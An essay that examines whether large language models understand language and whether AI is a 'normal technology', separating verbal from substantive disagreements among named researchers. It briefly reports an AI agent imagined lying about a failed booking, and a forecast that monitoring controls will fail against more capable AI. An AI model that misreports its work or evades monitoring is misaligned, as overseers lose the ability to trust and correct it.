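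A newer survey used a different question. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) gave 303 researchers a list of possible ingredients of intelligence between November 2024 and January 2025, and asked which ones current systems lacked. Only 36% ticked language understanding, which respondents could define as they liked. Højer and colleagues see this as a change since 2022, but the evidence for a change is weak, because leaving the box unticked is not the same as saying that models understand. For example, 47% did not tick embodiment, although ChatGPT has no body.

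### Four arguments and their premises

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows a book of instructions for matching some Chinese symbols with others. The answers he passes back seem fluent to Chinese speakers. Searle's argument runs as follows:

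1. The man does everything that a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. So running such a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Critics usually reply that the man is only one part of a system that includes the book, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand a word of Chinese.

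Premise 2 is persuasive because we imagine ourselves in the room with no idea what the symbols are about. But having no idea could mean that the man lacks a certain experience, or that nothing connects his symbols to the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad developed the second objection in 1990. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, he compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. At some point, the symbols have to connect to something outside language.

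In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply similar reasoning to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression e and a communicative intent i that someone can use e to convey. To understand e is to work out i. Communicative intents are about things outside language, such as coffee or bears. A model trained only on text is given many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

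In their illustration, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one islander. It can keep up small talk, but it has never seen the things the islanders write about. If an islander asked how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus would not know what to suggest.

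The weak point in Bender and Koller's argument is the step from "sees only expressions" to "cannot learn what they are about". Language models represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. Vision models do the same for pictures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the word embeddings onto the picture embeddings precisely enough to find the right visual concept from the text alone. This suggests that text preserves much of the structure of what it describes. The finding doesn't fully answer Bender and Koller, because a model trained only on text has no pictures to map its words onto.

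Their conclusion also depends on their definition of meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, and its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. If meaning is reference, the octopus has learned none, but if meaning includes sense, a language model's representations may carry some of it.

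*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that what a chatbot writes means nothing, however useful it is. Its premises are that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with a story. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she is talking about sports equipment. They think that most people would still call her statement false. If so, her intention must have fixed what "bat" meant, since the statement was true as her hearers understood it. She counts as having this intention if her concept of the animal led her to say the word, even without a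 conscious plan.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise by saying that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word refers to the animal or the equipment. This is true only where the text enters the model. Keller and Eisenmann use the same word to explain that later layers combine each word's vector with its context, so if "baseball" appeared earlier, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a vector, like a mark on paper, could stand for anything. But on their own account, Sita's mental representations have content because they match features of what they represent and explain what she says. Researchers can investigate whether a model's vectors do this too.

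The main argument that models do understand also concerns what is inside them. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands something when it contains an adequate internal model of it. This model must track real regularities, have a stable connection to its subject and support reliable predictions. Freeborn argues that current systems often meet these conditions, and so often understand. But he calls their understanding "fractured", because their internal symbols do not correspond neatly to the subject and do little to bring separate facts under general principles.

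Mitchell and Krakauer give an example of why good answers alone might not be enough to show understanding. BERT, an early language model from Google, did almost as well as people on a test that asked which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" often indicated the right answer. When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

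Freeborn's first premise, like Bender and Koller's, is a definition of understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience could accept everything he says about how these systems work internally and still reject his conclusion.

### Bender and Bubeck without the word

On 25 March 2025, Emily Bender and Sébastien Bubeck debated whether language models understand or whether they only mimic their training data. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, co-authored the octopus argument and helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models. Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, was the lead author of a 2023 paper that described "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4.

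According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that models learn only the form of words, not how people use them in particular situations. Bubeck said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder", and that one has to judge it by talking to a system and probing how deep it can go. By the end, he said that models are both parrots and sparks, and that understanding is a continuum.

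Bender and Bubeck made some surprisingly similar remarks. Bender said that a chatbot makes sense to us only because we make sense of what it writes. Bubeck suggested asking whether a chatbot has helped you understand something, instead of whether the chatbot understood it. Both remarks are about the user's understanding, and they are compatible.

To find out what they do disagree about, we can ban "understand", "grasp", "comprehend" and "know what it means". At least five claims can take the place of "the model understands":

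- It answers correctly across a defined range of questions.
- It has internal representations that mirror the subject.
- It has causal contact with the things its words refer to.
- It produces its words with communicative intent.
- It consciously experiences what the words mean.

This way of sorting Bender's and Bubeck's views comes from applying Chalmers's method to what they said. Neither of them has endorsed the result.

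The closest published scheme is in *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), which Keller and Eisenmann recommend as a way to deal with the problem of definitions. The paper describes two basic accounts of understanding, one based on a system's abilities and the other on its internal models. Either account can have further requirements about the system's history or experience. The paper mentions communicative intent only as something that critics demand of a system's history. Intent should be listed separately, because a rain gauge has causal contact with rain but doesn't intend to tell anybody about it.

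Chen and colleagues illustrate the need for such distinctions with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws but ignores air resistance, and gets 76% right. Dr Benchmark says LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply because it scores higher, while Dr Decode says EQUATION does because it represents how distance depends on time.

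For Chen and colleagues, which scientist is right depends on one's account of understanding. The method of elimination adds the question of whether the two scientists disagree about anything else. They might disagree about which program would do better on a time missing from the table. Only EQUATION can give an answer in that case, because it can calculate one. If both scientists know this and agree about everything else, their dispute is wholly verbal.

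People can also mean different things by "language model". Chen and colleagues distinguish between a general class of systems, one trained model, a trained model with tools such as web search, and a model working with a person. Bender's claim is about the whole class, so it would not conflict with a claim that one particular model understands geometry when a person guides it step by step.

### Answering correctly

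Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding entirely by how well a system answers questions. They start with a set of questions and a probability distribution over them, which says how likely a tester is to ask each one. A scoring function S gives every answer a score between 0 and 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". "I don't know" counts as an answer and may score well if the question is hard enough. The tester sets a passing grade, PG, and a much lower limit, RID, on how often ridiculous answers may occur. A system understands the subject if and only if it meets two conditions for a question q drawn at random:

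- its average score is high enough: E[S(q, ans(q))] ≥ PG
- its ridiculous answers are rare enough: P[S(q, ans(q)) = 0] ≤ RID

A reasonable value for PG might be 0.7. To choose RID, a tester can require the system to get through n questions without a ridiculous answer with probability at least 1 − δ. This means that (1 − RID)ⁿ ≥ 1 − δ. With 100 questions and δ = 0.05, RID is about 0.0005, or one ridiculous answer in 2,000. To be 95% confident that a system meets this limit, a tester would have to ask nearly 6,000 random questions and get no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest also asking for explanations, because a good explanation of one answer shows how the system would answer many similar questions.

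In 2024 they concluded that language models met both conditions only in very narrow subjects, such as naming capital cities. That conclusion applied to the models of the time, but the definition is still useful because it replaces a vague question with a testable one.

Bender and Bubeck both doubt that benchmarks show understanding. Bender points out that a benchmark covers only a small selection of what is out there, and that for people we design licensing exams instead. But exams raise a similar problem. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. We can assume a good deal about the experience and general ability of a law student who does that, but not of a model.

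Bender and Bubeck still disagree about how far models' correct answers extend beyond their training data. Bender said that having a model turn one text into another tests only how closely it has modelled that data. Bubeck stressed that models had advanced from school mathematics to problems that nobody can solve alone. New problems in mathematics are a good way to settle this, since a model can't have copied the answers from its training data.

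The results since then favour Bubeck. Keller and Eisenmann report that language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that sets high-school students new problems every year. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. Bender could still say that the models are extending patterns in mathematical writing. But if extending patterns can solve problems whose answers were not in the training data, we can no longer use that description to predict what models cannot do.

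The proofs are mainly evidence about whether models answer correctly. They show how good a model's best answers are, but not whether it meets the second condition in *Understanding Understanding*, which concerns its worst answers. A model could prove a famous theorem and still give ridiculous answers to easy questions more than once in 2,000. The proofs are also some indirect evidence about internal representations, because a shortcut like BERT's could hardly produce a long proof without errors. They are not evidence of communicative intent or conscious experience.

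### Internal representations

Researchers often look for internal representations with a probe, a simple program for predicting a fact from a model's internal activity. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Using probes, they could determine the state of the board from the model's activity, though the model had never been shown a board.

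Keller and Eisenmann report a 2024 experiment with Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. Lennart Bürger and colleagues gave the model true and false statements, recorded the activity in its middle layers, and trained a probe to separate the true statements from the false ones. Using activity from layer 12, the probe correctly classified 94% of a test set of clear truths and lies.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Anthropic's researchers addressed this in 2025 with a method called circuit tracing. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how some features activate others. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active and then led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California,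 the model answered "Sacramento", so its representation of the state determined its answer. The researchers said that circuit tracing gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other models give good answers despite having poor representations. Chen and colleagues cite a model trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well. When researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its predictions, the map contained streets that could not exist.

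Mitchell and Krakauer disagree with Keller and Eisenmann, and these experiments bear on their disagreement. In 2022, Mitchell and Krakauer wrote that people understand language through concepts, which are internal models that include knowledge of causes. They thought language models still lacked the abilities such concepts make possible, apart from "limited sparks" in the largest ones. In 2026, Keller and Eisenmann cited the Dallas experiment as evidence that a model trained only to predict text can learn symbolic reasoning.

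Researchers could make progress on this by changing one of a model's representations and checking whether everything that depends on it changes too. Suppose they change a representation so that the model places Dallas in California. If its answers about the governor, the time zone and the nearest ocean also change, the model has something like a concept of where Dallas is. If only its answer about the state capital changes, it has something much narrower.

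In the museum's account, neither Bender nor Bubeck makes any claim about representations inside models. Bender says that the claim of understanding is extraordinary and that the data needed to check it must not be hidden. Her demand is also fair for claims about representations, because outsiders cannot trace circuits in a model that a company keeps private.

### Causal contact

Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text lacks the contact with the world that meaning requires. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen disagree. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of their argument, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it, but when Lucy repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Language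 models also get their words from people, so Mandelkern and Linzen think that models' words can refer in the same way.

Both sides agree that the people who wrote the training texts had seen coffee and bears, and that a model trained only on those texts had not. We can apply the subscript gambit and say that a word refers1 if its user got it from people who had contact with the thing it names, and refers2 if the user has had such contact independently of what others wrote. Both sides can accept that the model's words refer1 but do not refer2.

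A real disagreement may remain about whether the lack of direct contact limits what a model can do. The octopus argument implies that it does. Current chatbots can suggest ways to use sticks against a bear, but they have learned from far more text than the octopus ever saw. Many of today's most powerful models also learn from images, as Keller and Eisenmann note, so the argument about systems trained only on text does not directly apply to them. A better test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images, to see whether the one trained without them fails at particular tasks.

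Mathematics is a special case because nobody can see or touch a number. If understanding always required causal contact with the subject, even human mathematicians would not understand arithmetic. AI-written proofs therefore cannot help either side in this argument.

To show that models are not sensitive to meaning at all, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the people who wrote the training texts spoke a language with English grammar but very different meanings. If the statistics of the texts stayed the same, a model would learn the same thing from them. But what people write depends partly on what is true. If "snow" meant fire, people would not keep writing that snow melts in spring. The statistics could stay the same only if the new subject had much the same structure as the old one. So the thought experiment shows that a model learns a structure without learning which things have it.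 That is an important limit, but it is much weaker than the claim that meaning makes no difference to the model.

### Communicative intent

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even borrowing a name requires an intention. If Lucy decided to name her pet aardvark "Peano", she would no longer be using the name to refer to the mathematician. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps only an intention to speak as one's community does. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see none that models can't.

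Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account makes the question partly testable. They describe how Sita would answer someone who asks the way from Jackson Heights to New York University. She interprets the names, recalls what she believes about the subway, and says what she believes. They think a language model does nothing like this and only calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. The Dallas experiment counts against this contrast, because the model reached its answer through a representation of Texas, which was not in the question.

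A model can represent Texas without intending to tell anyone about it. In another circuit-tracing experiment, Anthropic's researchers found that the model picks out possible rhymes before it starts a new line of a poem. This is planning, but the plan is about words, not what a reader will come to believe. Keller and Eisenmann also describe a test about a burglar who asks where the valuables are. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing him to the wrong room. That answer takes the burglar's beliefs into account, but GPT-4 might have learned it from crime stories.

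A stronger test would be to look for a representation of what the user already believes, change it, and see whether the model then explains more or less. If the amount of explanation changed, the model would have a state that works much like a speaker's intention to inform. Hattiangadi and Schoubye might then ask whether the state is *about* the user, and the argument would return to the question of causal contact.

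Bender and Bubeck may not disagree at all on this point. Bender thinks that the reader supplies the meaning of a chatbot's text, which is compatible with Bubeck's advice to ask whether a chatbot has helped you. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how both could be right. They say that readers give the text an "ersatz meaning" by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it, and that people can gain real knowledge this way.

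### Conscious experience of meaning

Mitchell and Krakauer report the argument that a model can use the word "tickle" correctly but has never felt a tickle. Chen and colleagues quote a similar example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, even if she can use the word correctly.

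Such examples are most convincing for words that describe feelings. It is less clear what experience someone would need to understand "polynomial" or "Tuesday". Chen and colleagues also point out that people often feel that they understand something when they don't, so the feeling is poor evidence of understanding even in humans. They suggest that experience may matter only as a way to build the right internal model.

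The museum records no claim by Bender or Bubeck about whether models have experiences. Bubeck said that treating chatbots like people is "not great", and Bender thought it dangerous to let users believe there is a mind behind the text. No accepted test could settle whether models have experiences, and for those who think that experience is more than behaviour and function, this is probably a bedrock dispute.

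### A verdict for each pair

The dispute between Bender and Bubeck is partly verbal. Bender reserves "understand" for those who know how people use words to convey things, while Bubeck applies it by degrees, according to how well a system handles conversation. Even without the word, they would still disagree about how far models' correct answers go beyond their training data, and in mathematics the evidence now favours Bubeck.

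They also disagree about what to do with chatbots. Bender wants schools, hospitals and courts to refuse synthetic text, which she considers worse than nothing, while Bubeck advises people to try the tools and judge for themselves. This disagreement may matter more than anything else they discussed, but it isn't part of their dispute about understanding. Bender could come to accept that a chatbot had helped a clinic and still deny that it understood the patients.

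The part of their dispute about the word "understand" also matters in practice. Chen and colleagues point out that a decision to allow an AI therapist might depend on whether people think it understands its patients. A regulator should therefore ask which of the five claims a developer is making, and which of them need to be true for patients' sake.

Bender and Koller disagree with Leyton-Brown and Shoham largely about what "understanding" means. Bender and Koller use it to mean recovering what a speaker meant to convey, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham use it to mean answering questions well. Both pairs could accept that a model might answer questions well without recovering what a speaker meant. They would still disagree if Bender and Koller expect a model trained only on text to fail at some range of questions that Leyton-Brown and Shoham expect it could master. A test like the one in *Understanding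 Understanding* could show who was right.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's dispute with Mandelkern and Linzen is also partly verbal. Both sides agree that chatbots produce useful text and that the words in it have a history of meaningful use, and they could describe this without saying whether the text itself "has meaning". But they also disagree about whether models could have the intentions that human speakers have. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit intentions, experiments on models' internals can provide evidence about whether they could.

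Mitchell and Krakauer's dispute with Keller and Eisenmann is mainly substantive. Both pairs care about what is inside the models but disagree about how much is there. They may disagree partly because Mitchell and Krakauer wrote before anyone had traced the path from Dallas to Austin inside a model. Mitchell and Krakauer also left open the possibility that models have a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

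The dispute between Searle and Leyton-Brown and Shoham is the hardest to judge. Leyton-Brown and Shoham follow Peirce in holding that two concepts with the same practical consequences are the same concept, so they think that once we know how a system answers, we have nothing more to learn about whether it understands. Searle thought that the man in the room could answer every question perfectly and still lack something. If that something is a connection between the symbols and the world, the two sides can argue about causal contact. If it is conscious experience, they are in the same position as the realist and the follower of Dennett, and banning more words will not help them.

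## Is AI a normal technology?

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) presents whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answered yes in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

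Two weeks earlier, another group had published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. His co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and the blogger Scott Alexander. Unlike most opponents in arguments about AI, several members of the two groups later jointly wrote out what they agree on.

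### Description, prediction and prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor explain that "AI is normal technology" is a description, a prediction, and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool that people control. They predict that AI's economic and social effects will come slowly and that people will stay in charge. They recommend that governments aim for resilience, meaning the ability to cope with surprises, and avoid drastic measures designed for superintelligence.

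People can accept one of these claims and reject another. "AI 2027" broadly accepts the description and rejects the prediction. It also accepts part of the prescription, such as requiring companies to be open about their safety measures, because this would help whichever prediction comes true. Someone else might accept the prediction but want strict limits on AI, because slow technologies can do harm too. If one person says that AI is normal and another says it isn't, they may be answering different questions.

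The two groups differ most in practice in what they prescribe. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that new laws to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI would be premature. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

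Alexander and his colleagues object to this in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They recall that in early March 2020 some people thought a COVID pandemic too speculative to worry about, because it depended on unproven assumptions. They argue that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of being safe. Both groups can state this disagreement without the words "normal" or "speculative", by asking how much a government should spend now on a danger that may turn out not to exist, so the dispute is substantive. It has also become more urgent, since in November 2026 the AI Futures Project called for pausing, or at least greatly slowing, the development of the most advanced AI.

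### What the word was supposed to mean

Many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they never meant this. Powerful technologies such as cars and social media had effects that nobody foresaw, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that AI is not normal in the way a hammer or a toothbrush is, and compared its scale to that of the industrial revolution.

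Suppose an investor says that AI is not a normal technology, because it will change every industry as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to have effects on the scale of electricity, but they say that it *is* a normal technology. If both sides stop using the word "normal", they may have nothing left to disagree about, in which case their dispute is wholly verbal. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have noticed that they were having many such disputes. They wrote in September 2025 that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that they had kept "normal" to signal that they were offering an alternative to the view that AI is exceptional.

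They also said that the thesis is a very weak claim, and that many readers find it "almost tautological". They are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They think AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that many steps separate a gain in capability from an effect on society. People therefore have many chances to intervene and need not worry so much about how fast capabilities improve.

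The claim that AI has no effects until someone deploys it sounds almost tautological, but "deploy" can mean two things. A company deploys1 a new model when it starts using it, even if only internally for AI research. It deploys2 the model when it releases it for use across the wider economy. Everyone can accept that AI has no effects until someone deploys1 it. The claim that it has no large effects until companies deploy2 it is much stronger, and "AI 2027" rejects it. The AI Futures Project lists AI companies, governments and armed forces as the three adopters that matter most, and in its scenario the rapid gains begin inside the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor need the stronger claim to stop worrying about the speed of development, because a company can start using its own model for research as soon as the model works.

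### The thesis without "normal"

To see what else the two groups disagree about, we can ban "normal" along with "abnormal", "exceptional" and "unprecedented". Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis then becomes a set of claims about the steps from capability to impact. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates four steps with programming. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users then write simple apps with it. Finally, society adapts, perhaps to a world in which everyone has highly personalised software. The thesis can be paraphrased as four claims:

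1. A gain in capability changes society only after people have built products on it, learned to use them and reorganised their work.
2. These steps take decades, especially where mistakes are costly.
3. Many of the obstacles lie outside AI systems, in laws, institutions and the need for real-world experience, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.
4. People can therefore shape AI's effects and stay in control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

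The authors of "AI 2027" accept much of the first claim and reject the others, at least for very advanced AI.

The two groups cite different figures about the second claim. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The AI Futures Project replies that only institutions could adopt such tools, while anybody can open a chatbot. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors in 2024 used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year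 before. It adds that, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

Part of this argument is about the word "adoption". We could say that a profession has adopted1 AI when most of its members have used it, and adopted2 AI when it has reorganised its work around AI. Both groups could accept that doctors and lawyers adopted1 AI very quickly and have hardly begun to adopt2 it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey that fits this well. It found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

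The groups still disagree about which kind of adoption matters. The AI Futures Project argues that hours of use are a poor measure of adoption, since a government aide could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. It also expects the boldest adopters to set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest necessary step to limit it. Chen and Stratton's study of 718 software firms supports the latter view for ordinary companies, because AI sped up coding but human review then delayed the finished product. The study is weaker evidence about an AI company whose managers are determined to remove every such delay.

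On the third claim, the groups agree that AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but they disagree about why. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety slowed each round of improvement, because developers could not let a car that drove badly gather experience on millions of roads. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and concludes that the cars took so long because AI needs too many examples, a weakness that better AI could overcome. The comparison is slightly flawed, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how people and objects move, but it does show that learning to drive on real roads doesn't have to take twenty years.

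### Is superintelligence incoherent?

"Superintelligence" causes similar trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor call the idea incoherent in its usual form, because intelligence is poorly defined and nobody can measure it on a single scale. They prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. The title of Ezra Klein's October 2026 interview with Narayanan makes the same distinction (The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, 2026).

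The AI Futures Project answers with a half-serious paper from 2017, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too, since a snake may be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who says that "more intelligent" has no meaning. But it does not show that a more intelligent system would also be more powerful, which is the claim Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute.

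The groups argue more productively about particular tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander and his colleagues object that evolution had no reason to give humans the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander and his colleagues are talking past them, because by "human ability" they mean what people can do with their tools. We can avoid the phrase "human ability" by comparing an AI system with a trained team that has good polling data and simple software. Alexander and his colleagues think AI could improve on such a team somewhat, though perhaps not much, so the groups are close on elections. They are further apart on persuasion, where Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to be little better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests.

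### A workshop that failed to find a quarrel

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop hosted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the two groups strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen helped him rewrite it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

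The six authors thought AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029. Unlike a human travel agent, an AI system might get lost on the airline's website, fail to book anything and then lie about it. They also agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that aligning AI with human values was an unsolved problem. They wanted independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and thought that no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems.

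The workshop resembled the second step of the method of elimination. But its failure doesn't show that the dispute is verbal, because the participants searched only the next few years. They say that they "wildly" disagree about the long-term future. The essay records several disagreements that they can state without the word "normal":

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen |
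|---|---|---|
| Can a company build strong AGI in a laboratory? | No, it will take feedback from use in the real world | Yes, by getting AI to automate AI research |
| Would outside bottlenecks stop AI that improves itself? | Yes, a lack of real-world data is one example | No, they expect rapid gains in capability |
| What do benchmark scores show about real work? | Very little, and people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Less than they seem to, but some are good evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research |
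| When will strong AGI arrive? | Not soon | Median dates of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen |

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with "AI 2027" about safety. They think people can control AI by means such as monitoring, even if nobody learns to align it. "AI 2027" predicts that such controls will fail once AI is much more capable than the people operating them.

Answering the questions in the table would largely settle whether AI is a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The dispute between the two groups is therefore mainly substantive, though many of their readers' disputes are mainly verbal.

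theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks that only one disagreement remains, over whether AI can do everything a human can, but better. Anyone who believes it can must conclude, almost by definition, that there will be no jobs left. This is too simple. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be able to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, but they think people will still control AI systems and decide how to use them. Whether judges remain human, for instance, depends on what voters will accept as well as on how well an AI system could judge.

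### What "strong AGI" hides

Before writing about strong AGI, the two groups agreed to define it as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans can, faster and more cheaply. But the Asterisk essay adds that Narayanan and Kapoor regard any kind of AGI as "a joint property of the system and its environment". The others write as though it were a property of the system alone. The subscript gambit can show whether this difference matters, though neither group has endorsed the result.

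Suppose a company has built a model that can do every job, including a hospital pharmacist's, in realistic simulations. No hospital has connected it to patients' records, and the law still requires a human signature on every prescription. The model is strong AGI1 because it has the required abilities, but it isn't strong AGI2, because its surroundings don't allow it to do the work.

The essay's first two points are that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. Both groups accept both sentences but may not mean the same thing by them.

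| Agreed sentence | If it is about strong AGI1 | If it is about strong AGI2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Both groups can accept it | The "AI 2027" authors would reject it, because AI research could accelerate inside a company long before hospitals change |
| Strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be normal | Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject it, because hospitals would still take years to change | Both groups can accept it |

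Everyone can accept both sentences, but only by reading "strong AGI" differently in each. If the term means the same thing in both, one group or the other has agreed to something it does not believe. Narayanan gave this diagnosis some support in July 2026, when he said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. However, the agreement is not entirely verbal. The words "and deployed" favour reading the second sentence as being about strong AGI2, and a footnote says that "AI 2027" expects AI to stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

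The same ambiguity affects the question of whether a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. If strong AGI depends on its surroundings by definition, then it can't be built in a laboratory, but this follows from the definition and tells us nothing about AI. A better question is how well a new system would do its first job outside the laboratory, which we could test without defining AGI. Suppose a model that only its developer has used starts work at an unfamiliar insurance firm. It might learn the job in a few weeks, as a capable new employee would, or its developer might need years of feedback from thousands of firms before it could do the job well. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that years of feedback would be needed, while "AI 2027" predicts that AI will become able to learn the job at least as quickly as the employee.

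### The agreed forecasts after a year

The six authors thought that in early 2029 the world would "probably still look basically like it does today". People would still do most jobs, strong AGI would probably not have arrived, and AI would "not be able to independently discover new science".

The forecast about science looked doubtful within about a year. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard 2026) lists results from six days in November 2026. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI released rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about the limits of computation, five hours apart. A Stanford physicist proposed a theory of quantum gravity after months of work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A historian took 22 minutes with the same model to identify the likely artist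 of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808.

People took part in all of these, so a defender of the forecast could say that AI did not make the discoveries *independently*. We can test this defence by dropping the word and asking who did what. The physicist worked with a model for months, and a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so the defender can point to some human contribution in both cases. The forecast is much harder to defend against the two rival proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that AI wrote both. Even if people chose the conjecture, doctoral students often work on a problem that their supervisor suggested, and we still credit them with the discovery if they solve it.

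A defender of the forecast could insist that a discovery is independent only if nobody chose the problem, started the computer or released the answer. That would make the forecast almost impossible to refute, but we would no longer learn much from it about what AI can do. On any ordinary reading, the forecast has failed for mathematics more than two years early.

Whether mathematics counts as science could also matter. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that new scientific knowledge often requires experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policies, and that society will not let anyone speed these up very much. A proof needs no such experiment, because a mathematician or a computer program can check it. This is a good reason to expect AI to advance faster in mathematics than in medicine. But the joint forecast made no exception for mathematics, so it still failed, even though the distinction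 explains why.

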